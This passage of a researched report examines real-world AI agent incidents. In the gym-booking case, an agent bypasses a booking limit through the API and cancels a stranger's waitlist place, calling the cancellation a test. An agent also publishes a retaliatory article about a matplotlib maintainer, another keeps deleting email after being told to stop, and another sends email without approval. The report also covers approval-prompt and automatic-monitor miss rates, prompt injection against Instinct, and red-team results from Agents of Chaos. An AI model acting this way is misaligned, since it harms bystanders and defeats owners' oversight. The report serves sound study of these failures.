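| Undo the cancellation | Replied that it couldn't add the person back | Called the gym, explained and asked staff to restore the place |
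| Write an email reporting the flaw | Wrote it, and sent it once Bird had approved it | Much the same, if they understood the flaw |

The booking software checked permissions when people made a booking or joined a waitlist, but apparently not when they cancelled, so the agent could remove the stranger but couldn't put them back. Men's Fitness points out that even if the stranger had noticed and signed up again, they would have had to join the back of the queue.

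A human assistant would probably have stopped at the first step, because the website would have shown them no later dates. The limit on advance bookings seems to have applied only to the web page that customers see, according to it-daily's *AI Agent Independently Hacks Fitness Club Booking System*, and the agent got past it by using the API, the channel through which other programs communicate with the booking system. An assistant who could program might have found the same workaround, and some would have used it.

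Far fewer human assistants would have cancelled a stranger's place. Bird had asked whether a move was possible, and the agent could have told him that it wasn't, as Android Authority's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026) notes. It could also have reported that the only way up was to remove someone, and let him decide. A human assistant would also have had reasons to hesitate, since the gym could ban them and Bird could fire them.

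The agent described the cancellation as a test, but a test that cancels a real booking has the same effect as any other cancellation. Security testers normally avoid this by creating two accounts of their own and trying to cancel one's booking from the other. It was also odd to remove the person at the top, who was closest to getting into the class, when cancelling the second or third person's place would have moved Bird up just as far. The word "already" suggests that the agent counted this as progress, with two people still ahead of Bird. Bird saw the message and objected. If Bird had been asleep, the agent might have cancelled the other two places as well.

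### How reliable the story is

Bird wrote a blog post about the episode around the time it happened and later deleted it without saying why. In it he stressed how friendly the agent had been: "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful." An archived copy lacks some of the details in ABC's story, so those details depend on what Bird told or showed the broadcaster about four months later. ABC had more than his memory to rely on, since it published part of his exchange with the agent. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reproduced that excerpt.

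The accounts differ on smaller points as well. ABC called the model Claude without giving a version, while the BBC, which drew on Bird's account, named Opus 4.6 and said the class was pilates. A reader of the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog noticed that ABC's story gives both "weeks" and "months" for how far ahead the agent booked. PBS dates the episode to August, which is when the news came out.

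Many people doubted that it happened. Bird's employer sells AI products to businesses, and the most popular comment in a Reddit discussion said to take his claims with "a huge grain of salt". Some readers of the archived post thought a language model had written it, though people also use chatbots to write up things that really happened. ABC didn't name the gym or the software company. The software company told ABC that it didn't discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic didn't reply. The day after ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency, issued a statement, ASD (2026), that summarised the news story and offered no evidence of its own.

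Still, someone looking for publicity would probably have kept the post online and accepted the BBC's interview request, which Bird turned down. The flaw is also common, and a model that can write and run code could easily find it. The episode probably happened more or less as he described it, but only Bird can vouch for the exact wording of his requests, which matters a great deal in deciding who was at fault.

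### The request, the website or the model

The case against Bird is stronger than most of the coverage suggests. He could move up the waitlist only if someone ahead of him moved down or dropped out, so he was asking for something that would disadvantage another person. He also asked just after learning that the agent had got round the gym's booking limit, and he doesn't seem to have objected to that. The reader of Schneier's blog who noticed the mix-up of weeks and months also wondered why Bird was alarmed to hear he had been moved up when he had asked for it. Since he works in AI, he might also be expected to know that an agent with live access to a website may treat "can you?" as an instruction.

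But Bird never asked the agent to remove anyone. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* asks what he should have said instead, and whether owners now have to request a class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off". Nobody would think to give a human assistant that instruction, but TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* reports that its writer has started adding a safeguard to every request. It would be less trouble to put a general rule in the agent's standing instructions, such as "never change anything that belongs to someone else, and ask me if a website won't allow something". The rule would probably help, but the model could still fail to follow it.

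The website is the easiest of the three to fix. If the software had checked who was cancelling, the agent's attempt would have failed, regardless of what Bird asked for or which model he used. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that AI had found an existing weakness faster than a person would have. Any gym member with some technical skill could have exploited it too. In *AI Genie in the Wild*, Schneier (2026) expects AI to find and exploit every vulnerability, and concludes that defences have to improve very quickly.

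That may be hard for the businesses most at risk. A gym usually buys its booking software and has no one on staff who could check it. A reader of Schneier's blog described a family friend with no background in software who was using AI to build a website for renting out a holiday home. If more people do this, they will put more insecure websites online while AI agents that can find the security holes are also spreading. Until now, such a site was fairly safe as long as nobody had a reason to attack it, but an agent could attack it just because it ran into an obstacle during an ordinary errand.

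A missing check doesn't give anyone permission, though, and the best argument for blaming the model is its own message to Bird, which said the system had no checks on cancelling "other people's reservations". So the model had identified the booking as someone else's, but treated the missing check as all that mattered. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes a series of incidents that summer, including several in AI companies' own tests, in which people likewise set the goal and the agents improvised the means.

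OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the same thing could happen with any similar program, and that the latest models from the top companies "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour". If he is right, a different model would probably have refused the same request on the same website. But Opus 4.6 was a recent model from a top company in April, and when millions of people use agents, models that usually refuse could still cancel a lot of bookings.

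ASD calls this kind of behaviour specification gaming, finding a shortcut that technically achieves a goal but conflicts with what the person intended. The term fits the waitlist case only loosely, because Bird did want to move up and the agent understood that. It lacked a limit on how to reach the goal, one so obvious that people rarely state it.

Andrew Kay, an engineering director at the security company Illumio, blamed all three, calling Bird's goal the trigger, the AI's autonomy the accelerant and the broken check the vulnerability. His account of the causes is fair, but most of the blame for the cancellation belongs with the model. Bird didn't know that anyone could cancel a stranger's booking, and the software company presumably didn't either. The agent had this information and cancelled the booking without asking. Who is legally responsible is a separate question.

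Both ASD and Men's Fitness recommend that a person approve such actions first. An approval prompt would have stopped this cancellation only if it had shown whose booking would be cancelled. If OpenClaw had asked Bird to approve "cancel reservation", he might well have assumed the reservation was one of his own and tapped yes.

### When many agents want the same place

Even if every agent behaved perfectly, the gym would still have more people than places. Engadget imagines agents "all jostling for that number-one spot" at the local gym. Agents can compete in the same way for restaurant tables, concert tickets and medical appointments, wherever a cancelled place goes to whoever sees it first.

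Suppose a popular restaurant has one cancellation on a Friday. An agent that checks the booking page every half hour, like OpenClaw's default heartbeat, will find the free table after 15 minutes on average, which gives its owner a big advantage over people who look twice a day. If 50 people have such agents, each starting at a random moment, the first agent will find the table after about 35 seconds on average. Each owner then has only a one in 50 chance of getting it, and anyone without an agent has almost no chance.

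An owner can regain the advantage by having the agent check every minute. At the November prices used earlier, 1,440 short wake-ups a day would cost about 86 cents on a small model, and less if the agent wrote a simple program to watch the page. But the other 49 owners can do the same. If they did, the restaurant's website would receive 72,000 checks a day instead of 2,400, for the same single table.

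This would do some good. Fewer tables would stand empty after late cancellations, and a nurse who can't look at a phone during a shift would have the same chance as someone who can refresh a page at a desk all day. The result is more troubling for medical appointments, because the patient with the fastest agent may not be the one who most needs a doctor.

Agents can also make places scarcer. An agent could hold three free reservations for the same evening and let its owner choose at the last minute. Bird's agent did something similar when it booked classes beyond the normal limit, taking places before other members could try for them. A deposit or no-show fee makes this more expensive, but it also penalizes people who fall ill.

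Restaurant booking services have mostly tried to keep automated customers out, as Resy did when it threatened to delete accounts. Such a ban treats someone who wants one table for their own dinner the same as a reseller who takes twenty. It is also hard to enforce against an agent that works in its owner's browser at a human pace, so it may mainly catch agents that disclose they are automated.

New York targeted resale instead. Its Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, in force since February 2025, bars outside booking platforms from listing, advertising, promoting or selling a restaurant's reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant. Platforms that break it face civil penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. The law was a response to websites where people sold tables they had booked for free, sometimes with bots. It doesn't cover gyms or clinics, and it doesn't stop diners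 from having an agent book a table they intend to use, however often the agent checks for openings.

The BOTS Act of 2016, a federal law on ticket sales, is closer to what Bird's agent did. It prohibits bypassing the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or the order in which people buy, and it can apply even if the buyer wants to attend. But it covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it wouldn't apply to an American gym class.

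Changing how places are given out may work better than trying to identify agents. A restaurant could collect requests for an hour after a cancellation and then draw one at random, with one entry per verified customer. An agent that checks every minute would then have no advantage over one that checks every half hour. The drawback is a short delay, which matters mainly when the table is for the same night.

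A waitlist has much the same effect because a free place goes to the next person in line, so Bird's agent couldn't help him by being fast. Once he was fourth, he could move up only if someone ahead of him left, and the software let the agent remove one of them. If the other people on the list had used similar agents, they could have kept cancelling one another's places until the class began.

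## An agent publishes an attack on a volunteer programmer

In February 2026 a volunteer programmer turned down code from an OpenClaw agent, and the agent responded by publishing an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library for the Python programming language, with about 130 million downloads a month. An article about a named person is harder to undo than the harm to the stranger in Melbourne, who lost a place in a queue that gym staff could have restored.

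### From a closed request to an apology

The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, sent matplotlib a pull request, a proposed code change that a maintainer can accept or close. By the agent's measurement, the change made one small step 36% faster, saving about seven millionths of a second. Willison (2026) noted at the time that the task was labeled "Good first issue".

Shambaugh refused the change because of that label. Matplotlib's maintainers set such tasks aside so that new programmers can practise on something real. Shambaugh had found the speed-up himself, and describing it for a newcomer took him longer than making the change would have. The project also requires a human who understands the code to vouch for every contribution, because volunteers were struggling to review a surge of poor AI-written code. Shambaugh closed the request with a note that the task was for human contributors.

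The agent described its response in *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the second of two posts dated 11 February. It looked through Shambaugh's GitHub profile and past work and found at least seven of his speed-ups that the project had accepted. One was a 25% improvement, so the agent concluded that he was a hypocrite for closing its request, which offered 36%. It published "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" on its blog and posted a link under the closed request. The link didn't work, so it deleted the comment and posted another. By its own account, all this took two hours from when it submitted the code.

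The article claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh (2026) replied on 12 February, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the article presented invented details as fact. The agent had also searched the wider internet for personal information and used it to argue that he was "better than this".

Shambaugh saw the attack as the agent's attempt to bully its way into widely used software, and compared it to blackmail. It was closer to retaliation, with some pressure on the project to reconsider, because the agent published at once and never offered to keep quiet in return for something. Its plans for further escalation included watching whether Shambaugh "doubles down", appealing to the other maintainers, and recording future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

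Instead, it apologised, both under the pull request and in a new blog post. The agent opened the pull request, published the attack and apologised within 59 hours of continuous activity. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* says the agent deleted the attack, but Shambaugh wrote later that it stayed up after the apology. The agent also kept offering code to other projects. Its owner came forward anonymously six days after the attack, and the agent's GitHub account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the owner to shut the agent down.

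### What readers believed

About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its article. This is his impression, and he was not a neutral observer, but the pattern is believable. Someone who read only the article would have learned that a maintainer had rejected faster code because an AI wrote it, and would have had no reason to suspect that the task was a training exercise.

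The code wasn't much of a loss either, because the maintainers later decided the speed-up depended too much on the particular machine to be worth adopting from anyone. One reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that a human newcomer would also have wasted their time. That is a fair criticism of the task, but it doesn't support the charge of prejudice.

The technology site Ars Technica added a second set of falsehoods when it ran a story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. His blog blocks AI programs from reading it, and he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotes instead. The site's editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, admitted that the quotations were fabricated, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published*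 (2026) records that by early March the site had fired Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the story and had used ChatGPT and an experimental tool based on Claude Code.

In this case, journalists published AI-written text, and no agent acted on its own. Shambaugh could also complain to an editor, who withdrew the story, whereas nobody took responsibility for the agent's article until the agent's owner chose to.

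### The owner's account

The owner described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Its job was to find bugs, fix them and submit the changes. The owner had it schedule its own wake-ups to check for replies on GitHub. The owner also told it to blog often about its work and its dealings with people on GitHub, so that the owner could read the blog instead of getting messages.

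The agent's job therefore included posting about the closed pull request, but not attacking the person who closed it. Most agents report problems to their owners in private. This one kept its work log on a public blog, so whatever it wrote about an obstacle went straight onto the internet.

The owner said most of their messages to the agent were five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent reported a comment on its work, the owner usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent passed on the angry reaction to its article, the owner told it to "act more professional". The owner did not explain why they kept it running for six days after the attack.

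According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This is good practice for protecting an owner's private data, but it doesn't protect the people an agent writes about. The owner also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did, which makes it unclear which model wrote the article.

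### Whether the owner ordered the attack

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

The last possibility is the easiest to dismiss. The agent researched Shambaugh and wrote two posts of about a thousand words each faster than a person could have by hand. The posts show signs of AI writing, while the owner's statement rambles, contains spelling mistakes and uses a different kind of apostrophe.

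This evidence is much weaker against the possibility that the owner secretly ordered the attack. The owner could have typed "write a post about this guy", and the agent would have done the rest at the same speed and in the same style. The owner could send messages throughout the 59 hours, released only a few examples of them, and may have wanted attention. Someone launched a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN within two hours of the story taking off, though Shambaugh suspects opportunists who had nothing to do with the agent. A writer at Pixel Envy thought some human intervention was likely, and a reader of Shambaugh's blog found the attack too different in tone from the agent's other posts. Shambaugh also cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

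The owner's denial doesn't clarify much. It includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Taken literally, they are an admission, but the surrounding sentences suggest that the owner left out a "not".

On the other hand, the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if its owner enjoyed the trouble. In its GitHub comments, the agent also mentions guidance from its owner only after the attack. Shambaugh's estimate of 20% seems reasonable, though perhaps a little low. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because the owner admits to sending the agent the message "respond how you want". If the agent received that just after the refusal, it was allowed to attack but not told to.

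### The instructions, the model and the missing supervision

If the owner gave no order, the most obvious explanation for the agent's tone is its standing instructions, which OpenClaw keeps in a file called SOUL.md. This agent's file began by calling it "a scientific programming God". The agent was to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. The most relevant instruction was "Don't stand down" when it was right, along with a warning not to let humans or other AIs "bully or intimidate you".

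An agent following that line has to judge whether it is right. MJ Rathbun had a speed measurement, which was good evidence about the code but had no bearing on whom the task was for. The file also made it easy for the agent to see an ordinary refusal as bullying. A human contributor given the same advice might have resented the refusal, but most would have looked up what "good first issue" meant before writing a thousand words about the maintainer's character.

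However, the file contained no instruction to attack anyone. It included the rule "Don't be an asshole" and a preference for "charm over cruelty". People who want a model to misbehave often have to use elaborate tricks to get past its training, and Shambaugh found none in this file. Much of it resembles OpenClaw's default version, which encourages every agent to have opinions and be resourceful. If this file was enough to produce the attack, many other owners may have given their agents instructions that could do the same.

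It is uncertain who wrote the crucial lines. The default file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the owner claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and the free speech line had appeared or changed. The agent had spent time on Moltbook early on and may have picked up ideas there. But the free speech line misspells "amendment", a mistake language models rarely make, so a person probably wrote at least that one. The file also required the agent to report any changes to it. Either the agent ignored this rule or the owner wasn't paying attention to its reports.

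The model's tendencies must have played some part, since it turned these vague lines into a personal attack. The text that models learn from includes many furious posts by programmers whose work was rejected. Shambaugh argued that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an article if asked through their websites. A reader replied that nobody would ask for an attack outright, and that a request for an emotional argument against discrimination would probably work.

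There has been at least one similar case. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that an agent named Tom wrote several angry blog posts after Wikipedia's editors banned it from contributing. Tom complained that editors had interrogated it about whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its own topics. Perhaps agents with blogs tend to write angry posts when people turn them down, whatever their instructions. But Tom's instructions may have encouraged this too, and two cases are too few to tell.

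An experiment could separate the file's effect from the model's. The file is public, so researchers could give it to several models along with the same refusal, run each model a hundred times and count the attacks. They could then remove "Don't stand down" from the file and repeat the test.

Lack of supervision is the best-supported explanation, because the owner admits to it. It explains why the article was published and stayed online for days, but not why the agent wrote it. An approval prompt before each blog post would have given the owner a chance to stop the attack, but someone who tells an agent "dont ask me" would probably have switched the prompt off. One reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested building limits into the software underneath the personality file, so that an agent could form any opinion but couldn't publish it on its own.

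### Cheap to publish, expensive to answer

The agent listed two commands for researching Shambaugh and a handful more for publishing the article on a blog that GitHub hosts for free. If the article took as much model use as the dental errand priced earlier, it would cost between 5 cents and $2 at November prices. Over the following days, Shambaugh wrote four long posts, spoke to several reporters and had to get the invented quotations corrected. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* adds that he lost a great deal of privacy by telling his story. Readers face a similar imbalance of effort, since checking each claim in an article takes far longer than believing it.

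The effort and the risk to their own reputation usually deter people from publishing unfair attacks on volunteers, but the owner of MJ Rathbun faced neither. OpenClaw requires no registration, and Moltbook asked only for an unverified account on X. Shambaugh found a few clues to the owner's location but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. Requiring agents to identify their owners would make such attacks riskier for the owners, but answering the attacks would take just as much work.

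Shambaugh stressed that no central body can shut these agents down. That is true of the program on the owner's computer, but GitHub hosted the agent's account and article and could have removed both. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record.

The attack did not get the code accepted, and most of the comments Shambaugh saw did not take the agent's side. He fears that it would have worked on someone with more to hide, and that one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people. Cost would not prevent this, but there is little evidence yet of how often agents are used for harassment. In November Matias (2026) was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting such examples, and linked to Shambaugh's post from nine months earlier.

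### Dating profiles that people didn't ask for

Shambaugh had dealt with the agent's code before it wrote about him, but June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, had no contact with any agent. The news agency AFP found her photographs under the name "June Wu" on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners. Chong said that she had no agent and didn't use dating apps, according to AFP's report in the Taipei Times (2026). The profile had nine matches and was the third "most wanted" on the site, so it may have misled other people.

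OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) attributes the fake profile to OpenClaw. It is unclear whether an agent picked the photographs by itself or a person told it to use them, though the result was the same for Chong.

Another profile surprised the agent's own owner. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026) reports that Jack Luo, 21, had signed up for OpenClaw to get an assistant. He told his agent to join Moltbook and other platforms to see what it could do, then discovered that it was screening potential dates for him. "Other platforms" could include a dating site, but a human assistant would surely have asked first. Unlike Chong, who had no agent, Luo could tell his to stop.

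Some dating apps ask new users for a live selfie and compare it with their photographs. That check would probably have blocked the "June Wu" profile, whoever made it. Luo would also have learned from the selfie request that he was about to join a dating site.

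## Deleted email and unwanted messages: when owners cannot stop an agent

An agent doesn't always stop when its owner tells it to. In February 2026, Summer Yue told an OpenClaw agent three times in about two minutes to stop, but it kept deleting her email. Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where her job is to get AI systems to do what people intend.

### An instruction lost in a large inbox

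Yue had asked the agent to check an inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to. The same routine had worked for weeks on what she called her "toy inbox". Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, and the summary omitted her instruction to wait.

Yue's screenshot, which Willison reproduced, shows the agent starting to trash every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. At 6 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing, then typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with a note to continue until everything old was gone. Yue had to run to her Mac mini to shut down the agent's processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI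 agents the keys to her emails*. Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover them.

Yue's own explanation, compaction, may be incomplete. It accounts for the missing order to wait, but not for why the agent acted when she had asked only for suggestions. Someone on X guessed that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had already deleted every such instruction she could find, but might have missed one.

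### Why typing "stop" can fail

OpenClaw already had a stop command. An early version of its help page, *docs(faq): add stop/cancel task + Codex subscription auth sections*, told owners to send "/stop" to end the current run immediately. The program also recognised a few single words, including "stop", "abort" and "wait", when sent alone. Yue's messages were longer, so the program treated them as ordinary conversation. Sending only "stop" would probably have worked.

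The model may misjudge or fail to follow an ordinary message asking it to stop, and the message may also arrive too late. By default, a new message in OpenClaw can redirect the agent but doesn't interrupt a command that is already running, and a single command can work through a whole inbox. Owners can change a setting so that each new message aborts the run. A stop command doesn't depend on the model's judgement, because the software around the model carries it out. But a command that works only with the right wording is unreliable in an emergency, because a frightened owner will type whatever comes to mind.

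Within days, the developers released version 2026.2.24, which added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the recognised phrases, allowed exclamation marks, and included stop words in at least nine other languages (OpenClaw, 2026). The code change, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, also covers Yue's third phrase. The phrase must still be the whole message, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, so "stop deleting my email" may go to the model as conversation.

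The chat command "/stop" ends only the agent's current run, while a separate command on the computer shuts down the always-on Gateway. The technology help site All Things How warns that OpenClaw ignores "/stop" from anyone who isn't on its list of permitted senders. Restarting the program isn't a reliable way to cancel a job either. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026), some interrupted tasks have resumed after a restart since version 2026.9.2. This is useful after a power cut, but it can also resume a task that the owner restarted the program to end.

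Better stop phrases don't prevent an agent from losing an instruction. Yue's agent apologised and told her it had saved a new rule to its memory: show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule is safer than one given only in the chat, but the model can still fail to follow it. Since Yue wanted only suggestions, the agent needed only permission to read her email. With read-only access, it could not have deleted anything, even if it lost the instruction to wait.

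### More than 500 messages from Boyd's agent

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw at the end of January and had it email him a news digest at 5.30 every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026).

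The Star doesn't give a cause, but a reply loop would fit the number of messages. If the program treats the agent's own message as a new one, the agent answers it, and that answer triggers another. At ten seconds a message, the agent would send 500 in under an hour and a half. The February release that added stop phrases also strengthened a filter that keeps OpenClaw from reacting to its own iMessages, so the developers were dealing with this kind of error, although the release notes don't mention Boyd. A loop with his wife wouldn't explain the messages to other contacts, unless the agent was also answering old or incoming messages from them.

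The same release stopped scheduled wake-ups from sending messages to private chats. It also changed the default destination for wake-up messages from the last chat used to none, so that they were less likely to end up in a conversation with someone else.

Boyd called the software "half-baked" and wrote his own security patches for it. Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, replied that it was unfinished and meant for technically skilled people who understood the risks. He said most security breaches came from users who hadn't read the guidelines. But Boyd was a software engineer, and his contacts hadn't chosen to use OpenClaw. If the program had enforced a limit of, say, 20 messages an hour, that would have contained the damage whatever the cause.

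Boyd and Yue had both seen their agents succeed at an easier job. Yue's toy inbox evidently never grew large enough for compaction to remove her instruction, so weeks of good results gave no evidence about that risk. She called her overconfidence a "rookie mistake". Boyd's digest went to one person and needed no reply, so it couldn't show how the agent would behave in a conversation. People naturally judge human assistants by how they handle easier jobs, because someone who remembers "ask me first" with 50 emails will usually remember it with 5,000. A better trial would give the agent the full inbox but no permission to delete.

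### Instinct's unapproved email and stored copies

Instinct is a personal assistant that owners text and can connect to Gmail and other services. Its maker, Spear Street Technology, has offered it by invitation since February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Consumer-focused AI assistant startup Instinct reportedly raising $250M*. Bhatia (2026) used it for email, flights and daily tasks for a month, and found it extremely useful but was worried about privacy (*I've been using an AI agent for a month*).

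In August Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, wrote that Instinct had sent an "innocuous email" for her without checking first, and she disconnected her email. In her post, reproduced in Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table*, she wrote that each successful action earns a little trust and one unauthorised action can reset it to zero. An approval step would have let her stop the email, whereas a filter for dangerous emails probably wouldn't have caught it, because it was harmless. The company behind Instinct later said it had made changes to prevent some actions, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026). That description is too vague to tell whether Instinct would now need her approval to send the same email.

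Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, disconnected Instinct from her Google account at 11 a.m. and received a summary of her inbox at 2 p.m. The evidence suggests that Instinct was using stored copies of her email. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026) reports that the last email in Instinct's records dated from before the disconnection, and that nobody has confirmed continued access to her Gmail account. Vellum, which sells a competing assistant, adds that Vo found the full text of messages in the data she exported from Instinct. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says instead that Instinct "continued accessing inboxes after access was revoked".

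So the disconnection probably did stop Instinct from collecting new mail, but the company still had the old mail, and the assistant kept using it after Vo had withdrawn her consent. At first she couldn't delete the records. The company then added a deletion tool to the settings, according to Peter Yang, another tester with the same problem.

Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised on 26 August, says that owners can withdraw access to Google by asking the agent or using the settings, and can delete the data already collected by deleting their account. Norton's *Is Instinct safe to use?*, which also promotes a rival product, quotes terms from 2 September under which the company may keep using indexed data after a disconnection unless the owner asks for deletion. An owner who wants to leave therefore has to disconnect the account and also have the copies deleted, though many people would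 assume that disconnecting is enough. Disconnecting in the settings is safer than asking the agent to do it, for the same reason that "/stop" is safer than asking the agent to stop. Owners can also cut off a connected service in Google's own account settings, without relying on the agent.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

An enforced prompt would have given Stanton a chance to stop the email and Yue a chance to stop the first deletion. But prompts work only if people read them, and the best evidence on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

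Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A better test is an experiment in which researchers gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 earlier prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

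Anthropic had an interest in that result because it was about to make the automatic check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people would probably be more careful with their own email. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because most owners would get tired of prompts too. Many Claude Code users had already found ways to avoid the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

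People rejected 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent showed them, compared with 3% of its requests to approve a single action. Plans probably contain more to disagree with, but they also give people one decision to think about. If Yue's agent had asked her about 500 deletions one at a time, answering would have taken her about 42 minutes at five seconds each, and she would have given the last requests little attention. One list to approve would have been easier to check, provided that the software stopped the agent from deleting anything else.

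### What Anthropic's automatic mode catches and misses

In Anthropic's automatic mode, a model rather than the user checks riskier actions, much as Sentinel checks what Muse sends. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. Under its rules, "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. The agent in the gym case failed to make that distinction.

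A fast filter looks at each of these actions and errs on the side of blocking. If it objects, the model reasons through the case more carefully and may allow the action after all. Before the launch in March 2026, Anthropic measured how this second look changed the results:

| | Fast filter alone | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, counted as harmless | 8.5% | 0.4% |
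| Missed among 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The full check interrupts far less work but lets more harmful actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The company wrote that the mode was a big improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to go back to the user.

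Prompt injection is another reason not to let an agent act without any check. Alex Cohen, a co-founder of Hello Patient, tested Instinct by emailing malicious instructions to his own inbox. Vellum reports that Instinct followed them and returned a summary of his open tasks. Newer models can resist such attacks much better. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in automatic mode, and fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded with the safeguards off.

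### Claude can now send email without asking

In August, Anthropic let Claude send Gmail messages. At the time, Claude asked by default before it sent, answered or forwarded an email. Anthropic told users that they controlled when Claude needed approval, but many still worried that it would send messages they hadn't seen, according to TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply*.

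On 22 October Anthropic announced that the following week automatic mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In that mode Claude can send an email without asking the owner, unless an automatic check flags it as risky or the owner's organisation requires approval. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* warns that the check can miss risky actions. Owners who want to approve each email can switch to manual mode or, where available, set the sending tool to "Always ask".

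The 89% figure comes from coding and may not hold for email. A harmful email can be harder to recognize than a command that wipes a database, because the harm often depends on who receives it. When Muse gave Matt Robb's address to a buyer, the message would have looked like an ordinary reply about a sale. Programmers can also undo many mistakes by restoring an earlier version of their code, but an owner cannot take back an address once a stranger has read it. An owner could reasonably let Claude search and draft without interruption but have it ask before sending anything to someone new.

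## Experiments with agents left to run for days or weeks

Most of the cases so far depend on what an owner chose to tell the public. Bird deleted his blog post about the gym, and the owner of MJ Rathbun released only a few of their messages. Researchers who run the agents themselves can record every message and command. Their experiments point to three separate causes of trouble: other people pressure the agent, the agent never rechecks a mistaken belief, or it pursues a goal further than its owner would want.

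### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents in February 2026 for *Agents of Chaos* (2026) and had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine, with an email account and 20 gigabytes of storage, and could rewrite its own standing instructions. The agents, their owners and the other researchers talked on Discord, a group chat service. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and two on Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the gym case.

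The published account describes 16 cases, ten of which are mainly failures. The main kinds were:

| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Obeying strangers | An agent gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails |
| Disclosing private information | An agent passed on emails containing its (fictional) owner's bank account and Social Security numbers |
| Overreacting | An agent wiped its own email program to protect a stranger's secret |
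| Wasting resources | Two agents kept answering each other for about an hour |
| Trusting a false identity | An agent deleted its memory files for someone posing as its owner |
| Spreading falsehoods | An agent emailed an invented accusation to all its contacts |

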